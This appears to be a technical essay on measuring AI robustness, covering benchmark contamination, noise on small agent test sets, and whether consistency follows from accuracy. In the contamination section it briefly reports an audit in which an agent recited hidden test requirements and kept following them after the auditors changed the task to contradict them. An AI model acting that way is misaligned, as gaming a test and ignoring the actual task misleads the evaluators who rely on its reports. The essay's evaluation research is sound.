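The reference models are usually fully trained, which also matters because effective robustness can change during training. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned networks already trained on large datasets by continuing their training on a smaller target dataset, either ImageNet or CIFAR-10. They measured effective robustness after every pass through the data. It rose, peaked partway through and then declined. By the end it was about zero on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks that started from random weights never had much effective robustness.

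Clean and shifted accuracy both rose while effective robustness fell, because shifted accuracy rose less than the line predicts for that gain in clean accuracy. A model stopped early in training can therefore have higher effective robustness than the fully trained model and still be less accurate under the shift.

The effect is not just an artifact of the fitted line, though. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP's mistakes differ from those of ordinary classifiers, and Andreassen and colleagues confirmed this for CLIP and for their own network at its peak effective robustness. Every ordinary classifier mislabeled the same 4.8% of the ImageNet pictures, but the network at its peak labeled 10% of those correctly. After fine-tuning, its mistakes became more like those of the ordinary classifiers.

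When a network trained on ImageNet went on to learn CIFAR-10, mixing ImageNet data back in kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63% instead of 39%, but didn't preserve any more of its effective robustness. Changing the order of easy and hard examples didn't help either.

Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy on shifted data. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, fine-tuned models on one small shifted dataset and tested them on the others. The CLIP models pretrained on the largest datasets lost the most accuracy and ended up less accurate than models pretrained on smaller ones. The choice of baseline can't explain this loss, because accuracy on the shifted datasets itself fell.

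### When the clean test has leaked

The problem of training data is worse for language models. Their developers mostly keep the data secret, so outsiders can't build a clean test set to match it the way Shi and colleagues did for ImageNet and LAION. The data may also include the benchmark's own questions.

Suppose a model's real clean score is 0.70 and its perturbed score is 0.55, exactly what a logit line with a slope of 1 predicts from the clean score. If the model then memorises the answers to a third of the tasks it would otherwise fail, its clean score rises to 0.80, for which the line predicts a perturbed score of 0.68. If the memorised answers don't help on the altered tasks, the perturbed score stays at 0.55. The model's effective robustness falls from 0 to about −13 points and its relative drop rises from 21% to 31%, although it handles the altered tasks exactly as well as before.

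Leaked tasks can also make a model look more robust than it is. If the perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged, as a timeout or a reworded request does, a memorised answer may still work. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the perturbation changes the right answer.

Models differ greatly in how much they have memorised. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which are language models before the final training that turns them into assistants. Given a few examples from a benchmark, some wrote out other test questions with their answers. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the problems and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base for 9%. A trend fitted to both models would partly reflect how much of the benchmark each had memorised. The paper also reports an audit in which an agent, in 23% of its attempts, stated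 hidden test requirements it had not been given. The agent continued to follow them after the auditors changed the task to contradict them.

The usual check is to test models on new or altered questions. The early examples used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set in the same style, and found that accuracy dropped by up to 8%, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). GSM-Symbolic, published around the same time, turned the GSM8K questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Models' scores varied considerably between versions of the same question.

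Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, repeated the template experiment in nine languages with newer models, five versions of each question, and reasoning off or at its lowest setting. These are some of the English results:

| Model | Original questions | Same questions, new numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 92.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 91.5 |
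| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 81.5 |

GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-4.1 tie on the original questions but differ by 12 points on the new ones. Either memorised answers or weak arithmetic could produce this gap. An error analysis of the English questions with new numbers found arithmetic mistakes in 14.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 4.0% of DeepSeek V3's, while the two models made logical mistakes about equally often. Perhaps the new numbers were harder to calculate with, or perhaps Gemini 2.5 Flash was already weak at arithmetic without reasoning and had memorised the original answers. The small effect of changing only the names doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a memorised answer would still be correct. In either case, the original questions were too easy or too familiar to serve as the clean score.

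Coding agents show the effect on longer tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated tasks from two benchmarks in which agents fix real software bugs, then rescored the ten leading submissions on each. Success rates fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. On SWE-bench Verified, they fell by more than 20% for tasks that take a person one to four hours and by less than 10% for tasks that take under an hour. Some of the drop may reflect which tasks were removed, but robustness measured on the hard tasks would still be relative to clean scores that are too high.

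According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because of contamination, and Anthropic excludes problems that its models seem to have memorised. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks and stopped agents from looking up solutions during the test, but these changes can't undo memorisation during training. For agents with web access, looking up answers can matter as much as memorising them. If an agent finds the answer online in the clean run, a perturbation that disables its search tool also removes the leak.

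The cleanest remedy is to write new tasks after the models have finished training and perturb those. Some evidence suggests that new questions help. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could guess a missing answer option, and all three succeeded far less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. But new tasks cost money to write, and they are no longer new once the next generation of models trains on them.

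### What is a standard agent?

Agents have no equivalent of the standard ImageNet classifier. Vendors train on different, undisclosed data, and many have probably trained their models with failing tools. The same model can also run in several scaffolds and at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, so ten models in three scaffolds at three levels of effort make 90 agents.

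The choice of models can change the sign of an agent's effective robustness. Suppose an agent has a clean score of 0.75 and a perturbed score of 0.60. If a panel of models in a bare scaffold follows a logit line with a slope of 1 and a constant of −0.9, the line predicts a perturbed score of 0.55, and the agent's effective robustness is +5 points. A panel of commercial products whose scaffolds retry failed calls might have the same slope but a constant of −0.5. The prediction would then be 0.65, and the agent's effective robustness would be about −5 points.

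Fitting the expected-score line to every system with published scores takes the least work, but those scores also reflect differences in prompts, scaffolds and graders. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that these differences can raise a score without any change in the model. And if every vendor trains its models to handle timeouts, the whole line rises and no agent looks robust, even though all of them have become more robust.

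Running many vendors' models in one scaffold makes it easier to attribute score differences to the models. But some models may do worse outside the scaffold built for them, and the results won't describe the products people buy. Using one scaffold also doesn't remove differences in leakage between models. On Multi-SWE-bench, the drop in score after removing contaminated tasks differed by at most 3.3 points between scaffolds that used the same model, which suggests that leakage depends mostly on the model.

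I think the best reference for testing a particular training method is the same model without that training, run at several levels of effort. The two versions share most of their training data and probably most of their leaked tasks. But changing the effort may give only a narrow range of clean scores, and the resulting line gives no information about other vendors' models.

Using models with published training data, researchers could run a regression similar to Shi and colleagues' and search directly for leaked tasks. These models are generally much weaker than the leading closed models, so the expected score for a leading agent would have to be extrapolated beyond the data.

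The panel should be fixed at a set date, or an agent's effective robustness will change whenever a competitor releases a new model. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) shows how a fixed panel could work, although it doesn't study robustness. It froze a panel of 34 models in March 2026 and fitted a line that predicts their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from their scores on SWE-bench Verified. Later models are measured against the same line. The prediction interval was ±16.2 points, so only a model far from the line would stand out. Google's models were on average 5.5 points above the line and Anthropic's 6.9 below it, so a panel with more models from one company would have produced a different line. Clean and perturbed scores on the same tasks should be more closely related than scores on two different subjects, but companies could still differ systematically.

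Researchers can also report several reference points, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice. *VanillaBench* (2026) does this for image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. It compares their clean accuracy with the best accuracy among ordinary models, the median, and the median of the top ten, calculating each with and without models trained on extra data. For agents, I would want at least two panels, one in a common scaffold and one of vendors' own products, both tested on new tasks. If an agent scores above what one panel predicts and below what the other predicts, any claim that it is robust should name the panel.

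The number of runs grows quickly. Two panels of 20 agents need 24,000 runs to test a single kind of perturbation if each agent attempts 100 tasks three times with it and three times without it.

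## How small test sets create false differences in robustness

Few teams can pay for 24,000 runs, and the usual way to save money is to test fewer tasks and run each one once. Xu and colleagues, for example, used 25 tasks per benchmark with a single clean run of each. A score from 25 runs depends a lot on luck, and because robustness measures are calculated from the clean score, that luck can make equally robust agents look different.

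### How far a score can stray

An agent's true success rate is the share of runs it would complete if testers had an unlimited supply of similar tasks. A benchmark score estimates that rate, and the standard error is the typical size of the estimate's error. For n tasks run once each, Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate. About 95% of scores land within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate.

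Suppose two agents have the same true success rates, 0.70 on clean tasks and 0.50 on perturbed ones, so both lose 28.6% of their successes. On 25 tasks, the standard error of each agent's clean score is √(0.70 × 0.30/25), or 0.092, so the score can plausibly fall anywhere from 0.52 to 0.88. Suppose also that the perturbed score is exactly 0.50 because the testers averaged many perturbed runs.

| Clean tasks solved, of 25 | Clean score | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
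|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.52 | 2 points | 3.8% |
| 15 | 0.60 | 10 points | 16.7% |
| 20 | 0.80 | 30 points | 37.5% |
| 22 | 0.88 | 38 points | 43.2% |

One agent could seem almost unaffected by the disturbance while an identical agent seemed to lose over two fifths of its successes. Gaps that large are rare, but smaller ones are common. In about 28% of pairs of identical agents, the two clean scores differ by at least 16 points.

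Image researchers have mostly avoided this problem because their test sets are large. On the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2, a score of 0.70 has a standard error of less than half a percentage point.

The standard error formula is also unreliable on small tests. An agent that solves 25 tasks out of 25 gets a standard error of zero, as if its true rate were certainly 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test's questions at random, also understated the uncertainty. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 25 out of 25, the Wilson interval runs from 0.87 to 1.

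### Luck in the run and luck in the tasks

Part of the luck is rerun noise, because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per configuration. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Results still varied when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero. In two such runs on one task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens (pieces of words) and then diverged. One run searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

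The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points on 500 tasks. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so on 25 similar tasks it would be about 6.7 points.

Other agents also solved many tasks in some runs but not in others. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of operations research problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted a group of 32 tasks three times. It solved 18 of them at least once but only 7 every time. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent gave mixed results on 16 of 32 test points.

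The rest of the luck is task noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) imagines two models that each always give the same answer to a given question. If one gets 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 50, the first isn't reliably better, since another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

The two kinds add up. If testers run each of n tasks K times, the squared standard error is

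SE² = (V_tasks + V_reruns/K)/n

Here V_tasks measures how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task, and V_reruns is the average variance of repeated attempts at one task. Suppose an agent always solves 40% of the tasks and solves the other 60% half the time. Its true rate is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, with V_tasks = 0.06 and V_reruns = 0.15. Its standard errors, in percentage points, are:

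| Runs per task | 25 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 4.9 | 2.4 |

Repeating each task soon stops helping, because repeats don't reduce the noise from the choice of tasks. With 125 runs, the standard error is 6.0 points for 25 tasks run five times each and 4.1 points for 125 tasks run once each. If an agent always solved the same 70% of tasks and always failed the rest, repeats would not reduce the standard error at all.

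Whether task noise matters depends on whether a claim is about performance on the benchmark's own questions or on similar questions in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, makes this distinction. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions without differing clearly across the wider population of similar questions.

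Task noise affects drops in score less than the scores themselves when testers use the same tasks in both conditions, because an easy set raises both scores and much of the noise cancels. Rerun noise does not cancel, and in the example it alone gives the clean score a standard error of 7.7 points. Even on a perfectly representative set of 25 tasks, the clean score could plausibly range from 0.55 to 0.85 and the relative drop from 9% to 41%.

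### Lucky agents look fragile

Someone who joins a pain study during a flare-up will probably feel better later, even without treatment. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average.

Suppose one of the identical agents solves 20 of the 25 clean tasks, a score of 0.80, through run-to-run luck. Its score on a second clean run would average 0.70, 10 points lower without any perturbation. If it then scores 0.50 under perturbation, 20 points of the 30-point drop come from the perturbation and the other 10 from the lucky clean score.

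The effect is worse when testers perturb only the tasks an agent solved in its clean run, which saves money. For the agent that solves 60% of tasks half the time, these would include all the tasks it always solves and half of the others. If it reran them without any perturbation, it would succeed 0.55/0.70, or 79%, of the time. The testers would therefore record a relative drop of 21% even if the perturbation had no effect.

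The same luck distorts any plot of drops against clean scores, because the clean score appears on both axes. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, call this mathematical coupling. If two measurements are pure noise with equal variance, the first correlates at −0.71 with the change from first to second. In many trials, blood pressure drugs seemed to work best in patients with the highest starting pressure, but this pattern disappeared under better analysis.

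In a more realistic case, a panel of agents has true clean rates that average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a disturbance lowers every agent's true rate by exactly 20 points. If both measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 9.2 points, the measured drops and clean scores will have a correlation of about +0.48, so high scorers will look fragile even though accuracy has no effect on the true drop. The bias can also hide a real tendency for accurate agents to lose less, so a flat plot of drop against clean score is weak evidence that accuracy makes no difference.

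### A flattened baseline

Noise also affects effective robustness, through the line that predicts perturbed scores from clean ones. Noise in the perturbed scores only scatters the points around the line, but noise in the clean scores flattens it. This happens because some agents get high clean scores by luck, and their perturbed scores are lower than those of agents that are really that accurate.

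The fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by the share of the variance in clean scores that comes from real differences. In the imaginary panel the true slope is 1, since every agent loses 20 points. The real variance is 10², or 100, and the noise variance is 9.2², or about 84. The fitted slope is therefore about 100/184, or 0.54.

An agent with a true clean rate of 0.85 has a true perturbed rate of 0.65, but the flattened line predicts 0.50 + 0.54 × 0.15, or 0.58. On average, this agent will show an effective robustness of +7 points, and an agent with a true clean rate of 0.55 will show −7. A researcher could conclude that stronger models are more robust than their accuracy explains, even though every agent's true rate fell by the same 20 points. Noise can therefore make strong agents look fragile when judged by their drops and robust when judged by their distance from the line. A panel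 with a standard deviation of 20 points would have a slope of 0.83, which is another reason to include weak agents as well as leading ones.

Medical statisticians use a similar line to adjust for differences at the start of a trial. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* describes a trial of acupuncture in which the treated group starts with worse scores by chance. A useless treatment then looks helpful if researchers compare changes and harmful if they compare final scores. Adjusting for the starting score with a fitted line avoids both errors. This works because randomisation ensures that the groups differ at the start only by chance. But agents differ in real ability, so a flattened line adjusts for too little of the difference between them.

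### The cost of the cap

Rabanser and colleagues cap the retention ratio at 1, which discards chance gains but keeps chance losses and so creates a large bias on small tests. If an agent's true success rate is 0.70 both with and without the disturbance, its capped ratio on 25 independent tasks per condition will average about 0.93, so the agent appears to lose 7% of its successes.

Averaging the capped ratios for several disturbances doesn't remove this bias, since each ratio has it. Repeated runs reduce it. For the agent with unreliable tasks above, five runs of the same 26 tasks in each condition would raise the average to about 0.97. Leaving the ratio uncapped is simpler, although noise in the clean score in the denominator then biases the ratio upwards, by about 2% here.

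### What each remedy fixes

Repeating the clean runs reduces rerun noise, which causes much of the trouble above. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with typical rerun noise on 500 tasks, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes nine runs of each. By the same calculation, with 25 tasks and rerun noise of 7.7 points, detecting a 10-point difference in clean scores would take ten runs of each agent. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two agents' drops would take about 19 runs of each agent in each condition, because that difference is calculated from four noisy scores.

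Official guidance supports the general approach but does not address this problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for independent testers, recommends running several trials per question, calculating how many questions are needed, and reporting error bars. It excludes tests of agents.

Testers can reduce coupling by using one batch of clean runs to place the agent on the clean axis and another to calculate its drop, so that rerun luck in the first batch no longer affects both measurements. The slope is still flattened because the first batch is noisy, and any luck in the shared tasks remains.

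An agent tester can also compare the second clean batch with the first to see how large a "drop" appears without any disturbance. *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale* used the same kind of comparison for trials of drugs for airway narrowing during exercise. Across the trials, the treatment effect depended on the placebo result with a slope of −0.691. Among 45 participants who had taken the placebo test twice, comparing the two placebo results gave a slope of −0.153, so noise could explain only a small part of the pattern.

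If the noise is known, analysts can correct the slope. For a line like this one, Blomqvist's method amounts to dividing the fitted slope by the share of the variance that is real, which gives 0.54/0.54 = 1 in the imaginary panel. In simulations of 500 children's weight gain, Chiolero and colleagues found that this method recovered the true relation on average, but that overestimating the noise exaggerated the relation. With ten agents instead of 500 children, the corrected slope would be very uncertain.

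In a paired comparison, testers run both agents on the same tasks and average the per-task differences, so neither agent benefits from getting easier tasks. Wang calculates the effect of pairing for HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions. At 50% accuracy, two models must differ by 11 points to count as different in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged reruns lowers it to between 2 and 4.

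Chance differences are larger for drops in success rate. Two identical agents with success rates of 0.70 on clean runs and 0.50 on perturbed runs, tested once per condition on separate sets of 25 tasks, can plausibly show absolute drops that differ by 38 percentage points. If the agents share tasks, the disturbance lowers their success rates equally on each task, and perturbed runs vary as much as clean runs, the difference falls to about 30 points. With five runs per task in each condition, it falls to about 14 points.

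Error bars need to be based on the number of tasks, not the number of runs. Testing 25 tasks in 12 perturbed versions each gives 300 runs, but a hard task may be hard in all 12 versions. Clustered standard errors account for this by allowing results from the same group to be related. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

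Effective robustness needs its own interval that includes the uncertainty in the agent's clean score, its perturbed score and the fitted line. For an agent that scores 0.70 clean and 0.50 perturbed on 25 tasks run once, the two scores alone give about ±27 points if their errors are independent and the line has a slope of one. One way to include all three sources is to resample whole tasks at random, with every agent's runs on them, then refit the line and recalculate the agent's distance from it, and repeat this many times. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way for ordinary scores. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations suggest that the interval will still be too narrow with a few dozen tasks. *Evalci* also corrects for the number of comparisons, which matters because ten agents make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of those pairs would seem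 to differ even if all the agents were identical.

The most thorough remedy is a hierarchical model, which estimates the abilities of all the agents and the difficulties of all the tasks together. A version suited to this question is

logit(success) = a − b − D × (δ + κ × (a − ā) + u)

Here a is the agent's ability, ā the average ability, and b the task's difficulty. D is 1 in perturbed runs and 0 in clean ones, and δ is the damage an average agent suffers. κ measures how much the damage depends on ability, and u is the part of an agent's damage that the other terms don't explain. A negative u means that the agent is more robust than its ability predicts. The model treats ability as unknown instead of assuming that the clean score measures it exactly, and it pulls each u towards zero when there is little data, so a lucky agent stands out less.

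Keller and colleagues fitted simpler models of this family to results from 22 language models on three question benchmarks and obtained narrower intervals than the usual methods gave. The fitted models also separate the two kinds of noise. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes that work, mentions two sets of questions on which the language models averaged roughly 83%. Results on each question were fairly consistent in the set about reading simple tables, but often varied between attempts at the same question in the set about logical validity. An agent benchmark whose results vary like those in the second set needs more repeats.

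This precision depends on the model's assumptions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model of this kind estimates one typical amount of variation between groups of questions, which can be wrong if some groups vary much more than others. Comparing the model's error bars with the clustered ones is a useful check. Ten agents also give little information about how widely u varies, and a single clean run per task can't show which tasks are unreliable.

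## Language models: does robustness simply follow from accuracy?

Separate robustness tests are worthwhile only if we can't already predict a system's robustness from its score on clean inputs. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that for language models we mostly can. They say a model that has mastered a task gives the same answers however people phrase the questions, so robustness comes with accuracy, and researchers can put less effort into measuring it.

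### The case for accuracy

The experiments covered nine open-weight models and six datasets: film reviews to classify as positive or negative (IMDB), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), answers to compare for quality (RewardBench), harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro), and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA.

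The study posed 100 questions from each dataset in 24 ways each, combining two prompt wordings, either two or four worked examples, three noise conditions (no noise, odd characters in place of spaces, or 70 random characters at each end), and two temperatures. This gave 129,600 answers in total.

A model counts as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agree, whether they are right or wrong. Its output consistency is the share of questions on which they agree, so it differs from a perturbed score. For example, a model that gets 90 of 100 questions right in each of two wordings has lost no accuracy, but if it misses ten different questions each time, it is consistent on only 80.

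Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across model-dataset pairs. The fitted line had a slope of 1.05, so 10 more points of accuracy went with about 10.5 more points of consistency.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also analysed ToRR, a 2025 benchmark of ten datasets of questions about tables, created by some of the same researchers. Its robustness score is 1 minus the average gap between a model's best and worst scores on the same example. At the dataset level, this score had a correlation of 0.91 with performance.

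Their argument has five steps:

1. Consistency rises with accuracy.
2. Arithmetic alone doesn't explain the rise, because models are far more consistent than chance would make them.
3. Once we know how good a model is at a task, it matters little which model it is.
4. Models keep improving at existing tasks until they get nearly everything right.
5. Consistency on those tasks will therefore come by itself, and measuring it separately deserves less emphasis.

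Few people would dispute that models keep improving, so the argument depends mostly on the claims about chance and about differences between models.

### What the random baseline rules out

A model that is always right is always consistent, and a model that is almost always right must still be consistent on some questions. For example, a model with 97% accuracy on a dataset of 100 questions gives 72 wrong answers out of 2,400. These can affect at most 72 questions, so the model must be consistent on at least 28. At 99% accuracy the minimum is 76, and below about 96% it is zero.

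To show that consistency does not simply follow from accuracy, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare the models with a random baseline. The baseline treats each answer as an independent draw that is right with probability p, the model's accuracy, so the chance of 24 right answers is p²⁴. This is 0.48 for an accuracy of 0.97, 0.08 for 0.90, and nearly zero for 0.80. On IMDB the baseline was between 33% and 54%, while the models' actual consistency was between 81% and 94%. On the four hardest datasets the baseline was about zero, and every model exceeded it.

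This rules out the possibility that models toss a fresh, biased coin for every answer. But the coin-toss baseline is very weak, since any model that knows some answers and not others will exceed it. The unreliable agent from the discussion of rerun noise, which always solves 40% of its tasks and solves the rest half the time, would have a baseline of 0.02% and a consistency of 40%. It would easily exceed the baseline even though its success on the other 60% of tasks depends on luck.

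The baseline also can't show that accuracy determines consistency. At 94% accuracy, the baseline is 23% whether the model's real consistency is 50% or 90%.

### Easy questions or similar models?

The 92.4% figure comes from pooling datasets as different as film reviews and graduate-level science. In the accuracies that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report, about 87% of the variance lies between datasets and only 13% between models on the same dataset. If all nine models were equally consistent on any given dataset, regardless of their accuracy, and consistency rose linearly with the dataset's average accuracy, accuracy would still explain 87% of the variance in consistency. Most of the 92.4% could therefore reflect models being more consistent on easier datasets.

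They partly make this point themselves when they say that competence at a task matters more than which model it is. But someone choosing a model for one task wants to compare models on that task, so we need the relationship between accuracy and robustness within each dataset.

In ToRR, the correlation between performance and robustness varies by dataset. Across the 14 models, it is 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions, one of the easiest datasets, but −0.11 on FinQA, a set of questions about finance. The FinQA correlation is low mainly because of Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest accuracy (4%) and the highest robustness score (0.63). A model that fails a question in every format has no gap between its best and worst scores, so it counts as robust on that question. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation is 0.61.

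*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. It gave 13 models paraphrased questions from four datasets, after checking the paraphrases with a language model and a second program that tests whether two sentences imply each other. Human annotators agreed that 92–98% of a sample asked exactly the same thing. The models always picked the most likely next word, so differences between answers came from the wording, not random sampling.

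Faghih and colleagues report how often each model's answers to paraphrases of the same question received different verdicts, such as right and wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this instability correlates with accuracy at −0.98. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models all scored between 94.0% and 94.6%, and were unstable on 15–17% of the questions. The correlation is also strong on a harder maths set (−0.85) and on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions (−0.83).

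It disappears on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where it is +0.11. Most of the models got fewer than 6% of the questions right. Qwen-2.5 7B was unstable on only 5% of the questions because it nearly always declined to answer, while Qwen-3 1.7B, which was about as inaccurate, was unstable on 47%.

These results support Ashury-Tahan and colleagues better than their own pooled plot does. Where models get a fair share of the questions right, the more accurate ones are steadier on the same task. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) similarly found, across 132,000 prompt variations, that prompts with higher average scores gave more stable results. *RoParQ* (2025) also found that consistency across paraphrases typically grows with model size, though gaps remain.

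More accurate models are steadier on average, but Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report a large exception. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. Chance would rarely produce a gap that big with 100 questions. On MMLU, a 6-point gap in accuracy came with a 40% difference in consistency, though the fitted slope would predict a difference of about 6 points.

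A third model fits the idea that robustness follows from accuracy even less well. Llama-4-Scout's accuracy on BoolQ was only 88%, 6 points below gpt-oss-20b's, but it beat the random baseline by 70.4 points. That puts its consistency at about 75%, about 19 points above gpt-oss-20b's.

This scatter is easy to miss because r² is 92.4%. The accuracies range from 34% to 97%, so r² can be that high even though a typical point lies 5 or 6 percentage points from the line. For ordinary ImageNet classifiers on ImageNetV2, the typical distance was less than one percentage point.

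At 94% accuracy, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b each give about 144 wrong answers out of 2,400. If these all fall on the unstable questions, gpt-oss-20b gets 44 questions wrong about three times in 24, while gpt-oss-120b gets 22 questions wrong six or seven times in 24. Spreading the errors over more questions doesn't change how many customers get a wrong answer, but it matters to a tester, because a question that gpt-oss-20b answered correctly in the test is more likely to be one that it sometimes gets wrong.

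### Equal accuracy, unequal losses

The 24 ways of posing a question had little effect on accuracy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that the choice of wording, examples, noise or temperature explained less than about half a percent of the variance in correctness. Their experiment therefore measures how consistently models answer under mild noise, and it can't show whether equally accurate models lose equal amounts of accuracy under more damaging noise.

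Several 2026 studies used harsher noise. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one letter with an adjacent letter on the keyboard in a tenth of the words. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high.

*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) compares diffusion language models with standard ones. A standard model writes from left to right, while a diffusion model starts with a blanked-out answer and fills in the words over many steps, in any order. The paper averages accuracy over 32 noise conditions, from typos to shuffled words.

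The hardest version of Xu and colleagues' multilingual maths tests changes the numbers in a problem and adds an irrelevant sentence. The figures below for these tests are averages over nine languages.

| Model | Test | Clean score | Perturbed score | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Four datasets, keyboard typos | 90.8 | 81.5 | 9.3 points |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning high | Four datasets, keyboard typos | 90.5 | 75.8 | 14.7 points |
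| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | School science, 32 kinds of noise | 86.0 | 64.3 | 21.7 points |
| LLaMA-3-8B (standard) | School science, 32 kinds of noise | 84.0 | 54.2 | 29.8 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Maths, new numbers and extra sentence | 79.1 | 71.4 | 7.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Maths, new numbers and extra sentence | 79.5 | 63.5 | 16.0 points |

Each pair has nearly equal clean scores, so the choice between absolute drops, relative drops and odds hardly matters.

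The GPT-5.4 comparison is useful because both rows are the same model, so a difference in memorised benchmark answers is unlikely to explain the gap. But Zhu and colleagues used only 100 questions per dataset, 400 in total, and the 5.7-point gap is about twice its standard error. Most of the gap comes from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, where reasoning mode lost 23 points and ordinary mode lost 6. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, reasoning mode lost 8 points and ordinary mode lost 16. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning carries early misreadings through more steps, but they couldn't look inside GPT-5.4 to check.

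They also swapped adjacent characters, and reasoning mode again lost more, mostly on GSM8K. These results are weaker evidence, because swapping the digits of a number changes the problem, and a model that correctly solves the new problem is marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that a corrupted number is still a valid number, so the model can't recover the original from the question. In four smaller models, 77% of correct GSM8K answers became wrong when the swap hit a number, compared with 33% otherwise.

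The evidence for LLaDA's advantage is more solid. It was more robust than LLaMA-3 in about 90% of the noise conditions on each of three datasets, and paired tests showed that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. But Yadav and colleagues found no such advantage in the second pair they tested, where the diffusion model Dream-7B and the standard model Qwen2.5-7B each lost about 20% of their clean scores on the school science questions. They conclude that robustness depends on a particular model's training and that diffusion by itself doesn't provide it. This contradicts the claim that only competence at the task matters.

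Five of the models in the multilingual maths tests had average clean accuracy between 79.1% and 81.5%, but their drops ranged from 6.5 points for GPT-5 to 16.0 for GPT-4.1. Memorised answers could explain part of this range. Model size doesn't explain it well. Larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family lost a larger share of their accuracy than smaller ones, while in the GPT-OSS family the larger model lost less.

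*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on working out what a user wants from a short message. The most accurate, Qwen2-7B at 71.8%, lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5-7B did. This ratio may be misleading because it comes from a single random set of typos in 500 messages, and a ratio becomes huge whenever the smaller loss is close to zero.

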